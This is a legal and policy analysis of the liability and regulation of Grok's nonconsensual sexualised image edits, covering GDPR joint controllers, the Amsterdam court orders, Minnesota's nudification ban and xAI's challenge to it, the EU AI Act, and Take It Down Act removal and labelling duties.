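Parties that together decide why and how to use personal data are joint controllers. For a public reply from Grok, these could include the user who asked for it, the developer that runs the model and the account, and the platform that publishes and ranks the reply. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a victim can claim full compensation from any controller that was involved in the unlawful processing and is responsible for the damage. That controller can then recover a share from the others. The victim does not have to work out which company's filter failed. She can also claim for distress alone, which the new Product Liability Directive does not allow.

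This fits the economics of common ownership fairly well. In the worked example, an integrated company took the right amount of care if it paid once for all the harm. Full compensation from either sister company has the same effect, provided the parent bears the loss. Small awards weaken that effect, though, and few victims of Grok's images could afford to bring a case like Asato's for about €7,000, the amount the Romanian court awarded.

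Joint responsibility is less helpful for deciding who must do what. Joint controllers can have unequal responsibility, depending on their influence over each stage. Korpisaari warned that the Court's broad approach could leave the limits of responsibility uncertain when several connected parties are involved. The Canadian findings have a similar weakness because they don't separate what a developer should have done from what a platform should have done. The Commissioner combined the analysis of the two companies to save time, and reached the same conclusions about both.

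Article 26 of the GDPR offers a partial remedy by requiring joint controllers to divide their duties transparently. For Grok, such an agreement could make the developer responsible for refusing abusive edits and the platform responsible for removing posts, finding copies and passing complaints to the developer. It should also assign responsibility for assessing any feature that connects the two services. A regulator that had asked for the agreement in 2025 might have noticed that nobody had assessed @Grok's pictures. But sister companies are not independent of each other, so a regulator would have to check that their agreement matched how they actually worked.

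### Judging image safety through privacy law

Consent is a good test for undressing someone in a photograph, because almost nobody depicted this way has agreed to it and there is little legitimate reason to do it without asking. It works less well for satire or family photographs, which also use real people's data. Requiring everyone's consent would push developers towards blanket bans on real faces, like CapCut's. The GDPR allows legal grounds other than consent, and countries can make exceptions for journalism and art. The Canadian Commissioner avoided most of these questions by considering only sexualised deepfakes.

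The GDPR's strictest rules also might not cover some of the most common abuse. They apply to data about a person's sex life, which the false advertisement in Russmedia clearly concerned. An edited picture of a woman in a bikini is personal data, but whether it reveals anything about her sex life is less certain, even if the person who asked for it had a sexual motive. The Court interprets the category broadly, and Woods noted that its outer limits are unclear.

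Stricter checks themselves reduce privacy, because a platform that must confirm that the uploader is the person in the picture will collect more identity documents and allow less anonymity. Korpisaari pointed out this paradox and warned that platforms might remove lawful but sensitive posts to protect themselves.

Privacy regulators also lack a settled measure of how safe an image generator should be. The Canadian Commissioner criticised the companies for failing to show that their safeguards were effective in "fully mitigating" the problem, but did not set an acceptable failure rate. The investigation relied on the companies' written answers and public information, whereas Ofcom's researchers tested Grok themselves. The companies' promised annual audits must include statistics on how well the safeguards work. To be useful, those statistics should cover wrongly refused requests as well as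 abusive images, and include images made in the app as well as those posted on X.

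## Orders and laws that forbid the function itself

A regulator that asks whether an image generator's safeguards are good enough must decide how often they may fail. A ban on the function avoids that question, because every forbidden picture is a breach. In 2026 a Dutch court, the state of Minnesota and the EU each imposed such a ban on nudification, though a federal appeals court has put Minnesota's law on hold. The bans differ most in which companies they bind and what somebody has to prove against them.

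### The Amsterdam case

On 19 February 2026 Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, applied for an urgent court order against xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company. The Amsterdam District Court issued its *Interim Judgement* (2026) five weeks later, on 26 March. The European Commission opened its case on Grok in January and had published no findings by early December. The Dutch judge could rule sooner because interim proceedings require only a provisional view of the facts.

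Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect other people's interests. Offlimits did not have to name any victims, and it did not ask for damages. This spares victims the expense and publicity of a claim like Jess Asato's, but they receive no money.

The judge ruled that digitally undressing a real person without consent breached the GDPR. CSAM needed a separate basis, because an image of an invented child may contain nobody's personal data. The judge used the general Dutch law of civil wrongs, which covers conduct that falls short of unwritten standards of proper behaviour. Helping users make CSAM plausibly fell short of those standards, even if the child did not exist.

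The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims, so the hearing was about whether their safeguards worked. On 6 March their lawyers had "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok could still make non-consensual intimate imagery or CSAM. Three days later, the foundation used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a sexualised video of him slowly undressing. Grok never checked whether he had consented, and the companies did not dispute this. Offlimits also produced a sexualised picture of an invented girl, whose age it put at about 14. The picture showed no explicit nudity, and the judge did not decide whether it was illegal.

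The companies replied that they had entered the same prompts and that Grok on X had refused them. They had not tried prompts that gave a child's age, because that was prohibited. The judge was not persuaded. The companies had also told the court that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance, which contradicted their claim that Grok could not make CSAM. And the safeguards they described covered Grok on X and the Grok website, but apparently not the separate app.

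The tests were weak evidence of how often Grok failed. Offlimits sent its examples to the companies only the day before the hearing, which left little time to investigate them, and a generator may refuse a prompt on one attempt and accept it on another. But Offlimits only had to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards, not prove a failure rate, and the companies then had to dispel that doubt. This standard seems fair for an urgent order, since the companies controlled the system and its records. It would be harsh in a full trial, because a determined tester can probably get at least one forbidden picture out of any general-purpose generator.

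The companies also argued that the user makes the picture and merely "uses Grok as a tool". The judge answered that a court can order a company to prevent harm whether or not the company is liable for it. xAI controlled what Grok could do, so it was the right party to stop the images. The Amsterdam judge could therefore grant an order without deciding who supplied Grok's pictures, a question that may take American courts years to settle.

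### Separate orders for the developer and the platform

The judge gave each company its own order:

| Company | What it must not do | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Generate or distribute sexual images using a function that undresses people without their express consent | People who live in the Netherlands |
| xAI | Produce, distribute, offer, display or possess images that Dutch law treats as child pornography | The Netherlands |
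| X Corp., which runs X outside Europe | Offer Grok as part of X while xAI is breaking the order on undressing | People who live in the Netherlands |
| X Internet Unlimited Company, which runs X in Europe | Offer Grok as part of X while xAI is breaking either order | As in xAI's orders |

Each company also had to confirm in writing how it was complying.

The orders against the platform companies require them to disconnect the generator if its developer fails to make it safe, but not to find and remove images. X therefore cannot defend itself by saying that a sister company runs the model, and xAI risks losing its main public outlet if it does nothing. The judge justified the requirement by citing how easily users could move between the two services. The platform companies had not argued that X's own moderation was stricter than Grok's. If they had shown that X reliably caught what Grok let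 through, they would have had a better case for keeping the two services connected.

The order on undressing protects residents of the Netherlands wherever the user is. The judge reasoned that a person living there suffers the harm at home even if the picture spreads abroad, so the order could bind X Corp. The judge had no jurisdiction over pictures of invented people that X Corp. distributed in other countries.

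Grok cannot determine from a photograph where someone lives. Blocking users in the Netherlands would not be enough, because a user in another country could still use Grok to undress a Dutch woman in a photograph. The only reliable way to comply is to stop such edits everywhere, so an order protecting the residents of one small country could in practice set the rule for the whole product.

Each company that disobeys must pay €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. If all three disobeyed, they would owe €300,000 a day, about 4% of the daily revenue in 2025 of the SpaceX segment that contains Grok and X. They would reach the cap after 100 days, having paid about 1% of the segment's annual revenue. A company that valued the function highly could afford that, but it would be openly defying a court.

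Another weakness of charging by the day is that a company owes the same amount whether it makes one forbidden image that day or 10,000. This gives the company a strong reason to eliminate the images completely, but little reason to reduce their number if it expects to miss a few.

The judge made the orders enforceable immediately, but it is hard to tell whether they changed Grok. xAI had limited Grok Imagine to subscribers a week earlier. In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised videos of famous women, which suggests that the wider problem continued. This doesn't establish a breach of the order on undressing, which protects only people living in the Netherlands.

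### Minnesota's law

Minnesota's legislature enacted a similar ban, H.F. 1606, which took effect on 1 August 2026. The two chambers voted 197 to 1 for it in total, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Lawmakers had heard from three women whose trusted friend had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of the pictures he used was a family photograph from a private Facebook account. One of the women said she missed two months of work and went into debt while recovering and helping to find the other victims.

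The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image or video to show an "intimate part" of an identifiable individual that the original did not show. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that individual. People are identifiable if they can recognise themselves, if somebody else can recognise them, or if personal information displayed with the image or video identifies them.

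The law forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting a user nudify a picture with it, or from nudifying one on the user's behalf. It also bans advertising such a service.

xAI clearly falls under this rule when somebody uses the Grok app. X Corp. probably does too when Grok replies in a thread, because X Corp. controls the website on which the user makes the request. But if somebody makes a fake nude elsewhere and uploads it to X, X has not nudified anything, so the ban does not apply. The law therefore reaches a platform only if a nudification tool is part of its service. It also leaves Section 230 untouched, so X could still claim whatever immunity it has.

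The attorney general does not have to prove that the company knew about the picture, that the person shown objected, or that anyone shared it. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue separately for a court order, punitive damages, and up to three times their actual losses, including mental suffering.

The state can penalize each use, so a company always has a reason to prevent one more image. The daily Dutch penalty does not provide that incentive. But per-use penalties could total as much as $50 billion for a business whose users made 100,000 such images, according to an xAI calculation reported by TechSpot. A court could impose much less.

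The ban exempts tools that require "technical skill", which the law defines as a human using substantial individual skill and judgment to shape the result. Traditional photo-editing software should qualify, but a service that needs only a typed request does not.

### xAI's objections and the state's replies

xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. The company challenged it as a whole before the state had enforced it against anyone. To win such a challenge, xAI has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. This is difficult because some of the legitimate uses are obvious. The Constitution does not protect AI-made sexual images of real children, for example. xAI could therefore be right about several troubling cases and still fail to overturn the law.

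xAI's best examples concern the breadth of "intimate part". The term, which Minnesota borrowed from an existing statute, includes the inner thigh and the breast. According to Gizmodo, xAI claimed that the ban might cover an AI picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The state replied in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that it was trying to stop companies from showing people's bodies in ways they had not chosen, not to prevent nudity. A fully clothed man whom AI puts into a Speedo has not chosen to appear that way, unlike a competitive swimmer photographed in one.

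This is a good answer for private individuals, because much of the abuse on X involved bikinis and underwear rather than full nudity, and a narrower definition would miss it. It is weaker for politicians, because people have always been free to portray them in ways the politicians would not choose.

The state argued that the law does not restrict satire because it covers only realistic images. This limit protects cartoons and crude montages. But a viewer can recognise the sumo match as a joke and still believe the picture shows what Christie's chest looks like. The state also suggested that satirists could use Photoshop, whose results people might more easily identify as fake. But a skilled editor can make a very convincing picture, and a fake nude harms its victim just as much when somebody makes it by hand.

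The exemption for skill makes more sense if the law is meant to limit the number of images. Grok users need no money or training and get a picture in seconds, so far more people can make fake nudes with it than with Photoshop. Other Minnesota laws punish people who share fake nudes, while this one targets the tools that make them easy to produce.

The law also has no exception for consent. xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the judge, "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," as quoted in The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. The state answered that a consenting adult can take a nude photograph instead. That argument works for an ordinary nude, but less well for a medical or artistic image of something a camera could not capture.

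xAI's other main complaint was that it could owe penalties even if it banned nudification, used safeguards and punished users who got around them. The state turned the company's own figures against it. In 2026, xAI had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for reports of child abuse. It also cited 244 arrests. Minnesota argued that these numbers proved how badly enforcement after the event was working. They could partly reflect better detection, since a company that looks harder will find more. But xAI would have had far less to report if its generator had refused the requests, so the figures do support a rule aimed at generation.

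The two sides also disagreed about when the harm occurs. xAI proposed that Minnesota focus on people who share the images. The state compared this to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. It argued that a person loses dignity and privacy as soon as Grok makes the picture and shows it to the user. This corresponds to the worked example's harm from creation, which a law against sharing does not cover.

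### Whose speech is it?

A court may examine the law more strictly if it regulates speech than if it regulates a product. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government normally has to prove that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. A content-neutral law only has to avoid burdening substantially more speech than necessary, which is easier to show.

Minnesota said that it was regulating what a tool can do, as it might regulate lock picks. xAI said that the law depends on what the picture shows. xAI seems to have the stronger argument here, since nobody can tell whether Grok has nudified someone without looking at the result. The state had a partial answer, because the Supreme Court has accepted that a rule can be neutral about content even if officials must read or look at something to apply it.

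Minnesota also argued that xAI had no speech of its own to protect, noting that the company's complaint described Grok's output as images "that users create". The state added that xAI could not defend its users' rights either, because the company claimed to ban what those users wanted to do.

An argument that helps xAI in one lawsuit can hurt it in another. Treating Grok's pictures as the users' speech strengthens xAI's claim to immunity as a host but weakens its First Amendment claim that Minnesota is restricting the company's own expression. Treating them as xAI's speech strengthens the First Amendment claim but makes the company look much more like the author of the images that victims are suing over. A court might find that the user and the company both contribute to a picture, which would give xAI some First Amendment protection without making it a neutral host.

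Several critics with no sympathy for Grok also considered the law too broad. Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that Minnesota's Supreme Court had shown legislators how to write such a law when it upheld the state's rules on sharing intimate images. He complained that the legislature had ignored that guidance and had not even limited the ban to non-consensual use. The Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported an early version of the bill but turned against the final one. It accepted that victims needed a remedy but thought the law did not properly balance that need against free speech.

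The US Justice Department filed a "statement of interest" on 18 August, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. It supported xAI's criticisms but, as Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* noted, did not explicitly ask the judge to block the law. According to The Next Web, the department objected that Minnesota's law lacks the limits in federal law on such images, which requires a knowing act, exempts matters of public concern and, for adults, applies only without consent. The department gave the example of an AI picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which federal law would allow and Minnesota's might not.

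The department also wanted a single national standard for AI instead of "50 discordant state ones". That political preference does not make Minnesota's law unconstitutional. The comparison with federal law is more useful to xAI because it suggests that a legislature can act against the same harm with a narrower rule. Minnesota replied that xAI's 70,000 reports had accumulated while those narrower rules were in force.

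### Three rulings, none on the Constitution

The courts have not yet ruled on any of these arguments. xAI asked for an emergency order on 29 July, three days before the law took effect and almost three months after the governor signed it. Judge Donovan Frank denied the request on 31 July, writing that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate" (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

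Frank heard fuller arguments on 19 August and refused a longer-lasting injunction on 4 September. The judge again criticised the delay and found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that winning later could not undo. Frank also said the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the ruling did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case. Frank called the constitutional issues "complex", as quoted in MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

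xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, blocked the law while the appeal continues, as Reuters reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was a single sentence and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

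The Eighth Circuit may have thought that xAI was likely to win on free speech, or it may have disagreed with Frank about the harm of waiting. The court gave no reasons, so its order is weak evidence of whether the law will ultimately survive. Because of the order, the ban operated for only two months.

### What xAI changed for users in Minnesota

xAI told the court that within two months it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and given Grok Imagine restrictions specific to the state, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. The company also reported that moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users had risen by more than 10%. The changes may have hurt its request for an injunction, because Frank took them into account when deciding whether xAI needed urgent help.

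The changes suggest that the prospect of large penalties quickly led the company to alter the generator itself, whereas X had first responded to the scandal in January by limiting who could use the image tools. Minnesota's state lawyers also pointed to the company's admission that it could turn the feature off selectively, which undercut any claim that a ban would force it to abandon image editing altogether.

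The 10% figure is much harder to interpret. It comes from xAI, which had an interest in showing that the law was burdensome. The starting rate is unknown. If xAI had been moderating 2% of prompts, a 10% increase would bring the rate to 2.2%; if it had been moderating 50%, the rate would rise to 55%. The figure also doesn't separate abusive requests from lawful ones. Users may have changed their behaviour too, for instance by testing the new limits after reading about the lawsuit.

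xAI maintained on appeal that Grok Imagine already had "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people. If those protections had been catching nearly all such requests, stricter rules would have had few abusive requests left to catch. The extra moderation must then have fallen mostly on lawful edits, which would support xAI's complaint about over-blocking. If the extra moderation mostly caught abusive requests, the earlier protections were not very rigorous. The public figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, though xAI's own records probably could.

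A better test would compare users in Minnesota with users in a neighbouring state such as Wisconsin, before and after 1 August. Reviewers who did not know where each prompt came from could judge which refusals were justified. The appeals court's order would provide a second comparison if xAI removed the restrictions after 2 October. xAI could run this study easily, because it has the prompts and knows when it changed the filters.

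Restricting Grok by users' location may also leave xAI exposed to lawsuits. The statute lets a Minnesota court hear a victim's case if either party lives in the state. Someone in Wisconsin can still use the less restricted version of Grok to digitally undress a woman in Minnesota, and she could then try to sue xAI in her home state. It is uncertain whether the law covers an image made entirely outside Minnesota. If it does, xAI would face the same problem as in the Netherlands, and changing the product for local users would not be enough.

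### The EU's ban

The AI Act's ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. It applies across the EU and, unlike the Amsterdam orders, does not depend on a charity suing the company.

The AI Act mainly regulates providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use one professionally. The company that develops Grok is a provider. X's Irish company could count as a deployer when it runs Grok as part of the platform. A social network that only carries pictures made with other companies' tools is neither, so its duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act. A private individual who uses Grok for purely personal reasons is also neither, and their conduct is covered by criminal law.

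The ban should make it harder for an integrated company to escape the rules by moving its generator to a separate app. The AI Office now supervises both Grok on X and the Grok app. The presumption that can excuse the developer of an embedded model from separate risk assessments should not help the company either, because it does not cover the Act's prohibitions. The Act's fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group as large as SpaceX, the maximum is far more than the €30 million the three companies could owe under the Amsterdam judgment.

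### Dedicated tools and general-purpose ones

Bans like these are easiest to justify for websites and apps that exist only to undress people in pictures. Much of the evidence that Minnesota's legislators received concerned these services. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told them that "nudify" apps had more than 24 million users in one month. In one study it cited, fewer than half of the apps included a question about whether the person pictured had consented. Shutting down such a service removes very little lawful speech, and banning its advertising makes it harder for new customers to find.

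Grok Imagine can also make colouring pages and restore old family photographs, two of the examples in xAI's complaint. The ban does not cover those uses, as the state pointed out. But xAI's filters have to separate them from forbidden ones, and a possible $500,000 penalty for each mistake encourages the company to refuse any doubtful request.

In the worked example, if the law penalises only creation, the integrated company blocks every request once the penalty reaches 12 units per image, not much more than the 10 units of harm that each image can do. If over-blocking also hurts lawful users, the total cost is then 9,000, compared with 6,333 at best and 10,000 with no liability. In that example, a very high penalty is therefore slightly better than no liability, but it loses most of the possible benefit. Actual penalties in Minnesota might be far below the maximum, but a company has to plan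 without knowing whether they will be.

Dunn suggested narrowing the law by focusing on consent, focusing on distribution, or adding a "safe harbor" for companies that act in good faith.

An exception for consent would remove the oddest results, such as a penalty for letting adults edit pictures of themselves. The Amsterdam order already has one. But the exception helps developers only if they can find out who has consented, and Grok did not check. OpenAI's Cameo feature in Sora was one way to ask for consent. Minnesota's law forbids a tool to nudify anyone even if it has a reliable consent check, so developers have no reason to build such a check for that purpose.

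Focusing on distribution would protect more private expression, but it would fail to protect people like the woman in Wyoming whose stepfather allegedly used the Grok app to make thousands of images of her. It would also put the duty back on the platform, even though the integrated company could have refused to generate the images.

Texas already has a narrower rule. The owner of a website or app is liable if they knew the person shown had not consented, or if they fail to remove the picture promptly after learning of it, according to Fortune (2026). This is easier on the owners of general-purpose tools, who usually know nothing about a particular picture. But it rewards companies for not asking about consent, and the picture already exists by the time the victim complains. The owner of a dedicated nudification site would have more trouble claiming ignorance, since they can expect that most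 of the people in the site's pictures never consented.

None of these rules is easy to apply to models that people run on their own computers. Minnesota's law covers downloads, but a developer cannot switch off a function for one state after users have copied the model. How the law's exemption for technical skill applies is also unclear. Installing such a model may take expertise, but the exemption depends on whether the user needs skill to shape the picture, and typing a request probably doesn't count. If strict bans make the large commercial tools safer, some determined abusers will move to these models, though many casual users won't bother.

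A safe harbour is probably the most useful of Dunn's proposals, because it would let the law treat a careful general-purpose developer differently from a nudification site. But good faith would have to mean more than banning abuse in the terms of service, because xAI had done that before Grok's account posted millions of sexualised images. A legislature could require the developer to test its generator against innocent-sounding edit requests as well as explicit ones, let outsiders repeat the tests, and fix the failures they find. Someone would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable.

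## Takedown and labelling duties

Even a careful developer's image generator will sometimes make a picture it should have refused to make. Some laws therefore set duties that begin once the picture exists, such as removing it or telling viewers that AI made it. Takedown laws usually assume that a platform learns about a bad picture from a complaint. That assumption makes sense for a host with millions of strangers' uploads, but much less sense for a company whose own chatbot made and posted the picture.

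### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images of a real person, including realistic AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The act also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images on request.

A valid request must be in writing and contain:

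- the signature of the person shown, or of someone authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the picture is non-consensual, with any relevant details
- contact details

The platform must then remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most. In the same period, it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the Act, explained in guidance for businesses that victims do not have to report each copy or have an account on the platform.

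A 48-hour removal deadline is long for a large social network. X took about 17 hours to remove the most prominent fake image of Taylor Swift, so it would have met this deadline even if she had sent a valid request as soon as the image appeared.

The Act also covers fewer pictures than people following the public debate about Grok might expect. Its definition of an intimate image, taken from a 2022 statute, includes exposed genitals and female nipples, sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct, but not a woman in an ordinary bikini. Even if the removal duty had already applied in January, it would not have covered many of the pictures that Grok's account posted that month.

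The duty applies to any intimate image the Act covers that is "published on the covered platform", whoever made it. X therefore can't avoid the duty by arguing that Grok's replies are the company's own content, though it could at least try that argument under the UK's Online Safety Act.

It is less clear whether the separate Grok app is covered. A service is a covered platform if it serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", or if it publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. According to *Take It Down Act*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the test appears to apply to each service rather than to the company as a whole. X clearly qualifies as a forum, but the Grok app is mainly a chatbot. Its developer would deny that publishing or hosting such images is part of its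 regular business, because its terms forbid them.

### Enforcement so far

On 19 May the FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty and opened a website where victims can complain about platforms. It had already sent reminders to large technology companies, including X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. A platform can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, so ignoring 1,000 valid requests could cost about $53 million. The Act itself gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores their requests.

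The next day the agency sent warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. In its template letter, the FTC (2026) wrote that staff had "reason to believe" that the recipient was a covered platform and had failed to provide a removal process. The letters were not formal findings, but they suggest that the agency is willing to apply the Act to companies that make the images as well as those that carry them. That could help someone whose picture is stored in the Grok app. But the removal duty only requires a nudification company to accept complaints and delete what victims report, and the company could do both while continuing to make new pictures.

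Prosecutors have gone further against sites that publish deepfakes. In June the Justice Department seized domains that had carried fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* called these the first domain seizures under the Act.

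In September the FTC was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that it had sued or fined any platform for failing to remove a picture. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, predicted in Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* that enforcement would be uneven, with platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, facing little consequence whether or not they complied. The Justice Department's support for xAI in Minnesota is consistent with her prediction, but the absence of a public case against any platform after six months is not evidence that the FTC has favoured X.

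Critics also worry that platforms will remove too much. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, but it contains no appeal process for the person who posted it and no specific penalty for a false request. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) accepted that non-consensual imagery is a serious harm but called the law "a weapon of mass censorship". Pfefferkorn was especially concerned about false reports targeting trans people, sex workers and political speech. Trump lent critics some support when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too."

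An integrated company is better placed than an ordinary host to deal with false takedown requests. If somebody reports a picture that Grok made, the company can look up the original photograph and the user's instructions, whereas an ordinary host usually has only the picture and the complainant's account.

### When the company made the picture itself

The removal duty starts only when a valid request arrives. If Grok's account posts a fake nude and the woman in it never finds out, the Act does not require X to remove it, even though the company's records show that its model made the picture. A stranger who notices the abuse cannot trigger the 48-hour deadline unless the woman authorises them to act for her.

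X can know that it made a picture without knowing that the picture is non-consensual. Some adult performers asked Grok to sexualise their own photographs, and a rule that treated every nude as if someone had reported it would remove those pictures too. But X often has good evidence about consent, because it knows which account posted the original photograph and which account asked for the edit. If a stranger asked for the edit and the result shows the person naked, X has strong grounds for suspicion even without a complaint.

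For pictures that the company both makes and posts, the sensible rule is to check before publication and use removal on request for what the check misses. A legislature could instead treat the facts above as notice and start the 48-hour removal period when Grok posts the picture. But a check that can identify a fake nude an hour after it appears can usually identify it beforehand, so this rule would let the company publish it first for no good reason.

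The duty to remove copies also suits ordinary uploads better than AI edits. Strangers used Grok to undress one student in a photograph in stages, and each stage produced a different picture. Even if several of these pictures met the Act's definition, they would not be "identical", so she might have to report each one. An integrated company could find them all by searching its records for edits of the same photograph, but the Act does not require it to do so, or to stop Grok from making the same picture again. China's rules, by contrast, require a developer that finds illegal output to correct the model.

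A platform might also claim that a copy was not "known" because it had never looked for copies. The FTC appears to reject that reading, since it states in its guidance that platforms "must find" duplicates, but no court has settled the point. An integrated company would find it especially hard to claim it did not know of copies that appear in its own generation records.

The criminal offence is also hard to apply to Grok. In *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025), Latham & Watkins interprets it as aimed at users who post such images rather than at platforms. When Grok replies in a thread, the user requests the image and the company's account posts it, so each can claim that the other published it. A corporation can count as a "person" under US communications law, but prosecutors would have to prove that it published the image "knowingly", which is difficult if no employee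 saw it.

The company would have less success with a defence that Congress extended to the new offence. It protects those who only provide access to systems they do not control, and it does not cover creating the content. It could help an internet provider that someone used to reach X, but probably not the company that runs Grok.

### Do removal duties work?

The best takedown experiment on X predates the Act. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used AI to create five fictional people and 50 realistic nude images of them. They posted the images from ten new accounts, reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement, and monitored them for three weeks.

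X removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity and took no action against the accounts that had posted them.

A gap of 25 to zero is far too large to be due to chance, even though the images in each group came from only five accounts. The researchers attribute it to the law. An American platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from copyright claims, while Section 230 usually protects it if it ignores a report of a fake nude. X's copyright team may also have been better organised, but the legal duty gives X a good reason to organise it well. The result suggests that X can act quickly when it has to, and that victims could not rely on its voluntary policy.

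Copyright was a poor substitute for a removal law. A woman usually owns the copyright in her own selfie but not in a picture a friend took of her, and a copyright notice requires her to give her full name and address. The Take It Down Act drops the ownership requirement but keeps a notice backed by penalties.

It is unclear whether X now treats the two kinds of report alike. Indicator reviewed 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May and found some way to report AI-made intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that named the Act. The review checked whether people could find a reporting form but did not test whether platforms acted on reports. Fontana and colleagues summarise a separate study of victims' experiences, which found that reporting processes were often opaque, hostile and ineffective.

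Repeating the 2024 experiment under the Act would be difficult. A valid request needs a signature from a real person who believes that the picture is non-consensual, so researchers could not honestly submit one for a fictional person or a willing volunteer. The platforms' own records would be a better source. The FTC's reminder to companies, the *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, advised them to give every request an identifying number. If X does this, the agency could ask it for the time of each request and removal, and publish the results without naming victims.

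A law that improves removal on X might also send abusers elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) covers 4chan and two unnamed sites over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. It examines what happened after the House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepfakes, a leading site for fake pornography, closed a week later.

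The study compared sections devoted to deepfakes with other pornographic sections of the same site. For each deepfake section, it used a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure. The control was a weighted average of the other sections that, as a whole, had followed a similar path to the deepfake section before the vote.

| Site and section | Average weekly difference from the estimate |
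|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts |
| Website A, fakes and AI | 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more posts and 11 more newly active contributors |
| Website B, fakes | No significant change in posts |
| Website B, celebrities | No significant change in posts |

The 4chan increase is large relative to the section's average of about 10,300 posts a week over the whole period. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the section, 86% asked for AI-made or otherwise faked sexual images of real people, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals. The statistical evidence is weaker for this increase than for the others. The section diverged from its estimate more than any of nine comparison sections did, which would happen by chance one time in ten. 4chan had also been offline for most of the two weeks before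 the vote.

These results do not show that the Act caused more abuse. AI image tools were improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased activity in deepfake sections without affecting ordinary pornography, so comparing the two does not control for this. Activity on Website A began rising in March, before the vote. Some of the later increase probably came from MrDeepfakes users who needed a new site, and data from three forums is not enough to tell whether total activity across the internet rose or fell.

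The study also ended almost eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so it does not test the 48-hour duty. It is good evidence that passing a law and losing one large site did not drive people away from these forums. The 48-hour duty may work better on X, which has advertisers and a business to protect, than on a forum whose users come for fake nudes.

### Who has to label what

AI labels are meant for viewers, but the underlying marks can also help a platform recognise a picture and find copies. The EU, California and India all divide marking and labelling duties between the generator and others further down the distribution chain.

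Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of an image generator to mark its output in a form that software can read. Separately, a business that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, although generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act places no labelling duty on a platform that only carries someone else's deepfake, or on a private individual who posts one for personal reasons. Whichever company runs Grok's account on X would probably have to disclose that the account's deepfakes are artificial. If a user uploads the same picture made with another tool, any duty on X to label it has to come from the platform's risk-mitigation obligations under the Digital Services Act.

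California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Since August 2026, their developers have had to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio. The mark contains the company's name, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Developers must also offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool.

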